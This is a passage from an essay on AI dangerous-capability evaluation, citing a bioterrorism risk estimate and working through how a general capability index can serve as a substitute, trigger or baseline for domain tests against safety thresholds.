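The thresholds themselves are further from a benchmark than the word "capability" suggests. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the harm implied by a hypothetical test result. In this case, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a further study of operational risk also finds significant results. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, or about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The uncertainty is large, as the report acknowledges, but if 10 percentage points can matter this much, there is little room for error in predicting a test score from a general index, or in predicting what people can do from that score.

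### Substitute, trigger or baseline

A general index can play three different roles in a safety process, and they require different things of it.

| Role | What the developer does | What has to be true | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Chooses safeguards from the index alone | Residuals are small compared with the distance to the threshold | A specialised model crosses unnoticed |
| Trigger | Starts closer testing when the index reaches a set level | Large leads are rare below that level | The trigger is too late for a specialised model |
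| Baseline | Tests the domain and compares the result with the index's prediction | The index and the domain test share few benchmarks | The comparison hides a risk that is high but expected |

Suppose a model's general level is 156, the threshold is 165, and residuals again have a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that uses the index instead of a domain test would estimate a 4% chance that the model is past the threshold. If a domain test put the model's ability in that domain at 165, with a standard error of 3, the estimate from the test alone would be 50%.

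Using the index as a baseline means combining its prediction with the test result. The test gets a weight of 5² / (5² + 3²), or 74%, so the best estimate of the model's domain ability is 162.6, and the chance that it is past the threshold is about 18%. Most of the nine-point gap between the prediction and the test result is probably real, though some of it is probably noise. A developer with these numbers would have good reason to run a larger test before release.

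The calculation ignores error in the index and assumes residuals are normally distributed. If the developer knows it trained the model heavily in that domain, residuals from earlier models are a poor guide and the test deserves more weight. The baseline also has to come from other domains, because an index with many cyber benchmarks would rise with a model's cyber skills and understate a cyber lead.

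The index works best as a trigger for expensive studies. The trigger needs a margin to allow for unusual models, so with the residuals assumed here, closer testing would begin about 8 points below the threshold. Triggers that don't depend on the index also help, such as new training data in a hazardous domain or an unexpected result on a cheap domain test. Running the cheap tests on every model would catch many models that are ordinary in general but exceptional in one respect.

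A rise in the general index could also prompt evaluators to look for hazards that nobody has defined yet. Domain tests cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The index can't identify these dangers either, but a large jump would be a reason to let experts explore the model without a fixed list of questions.
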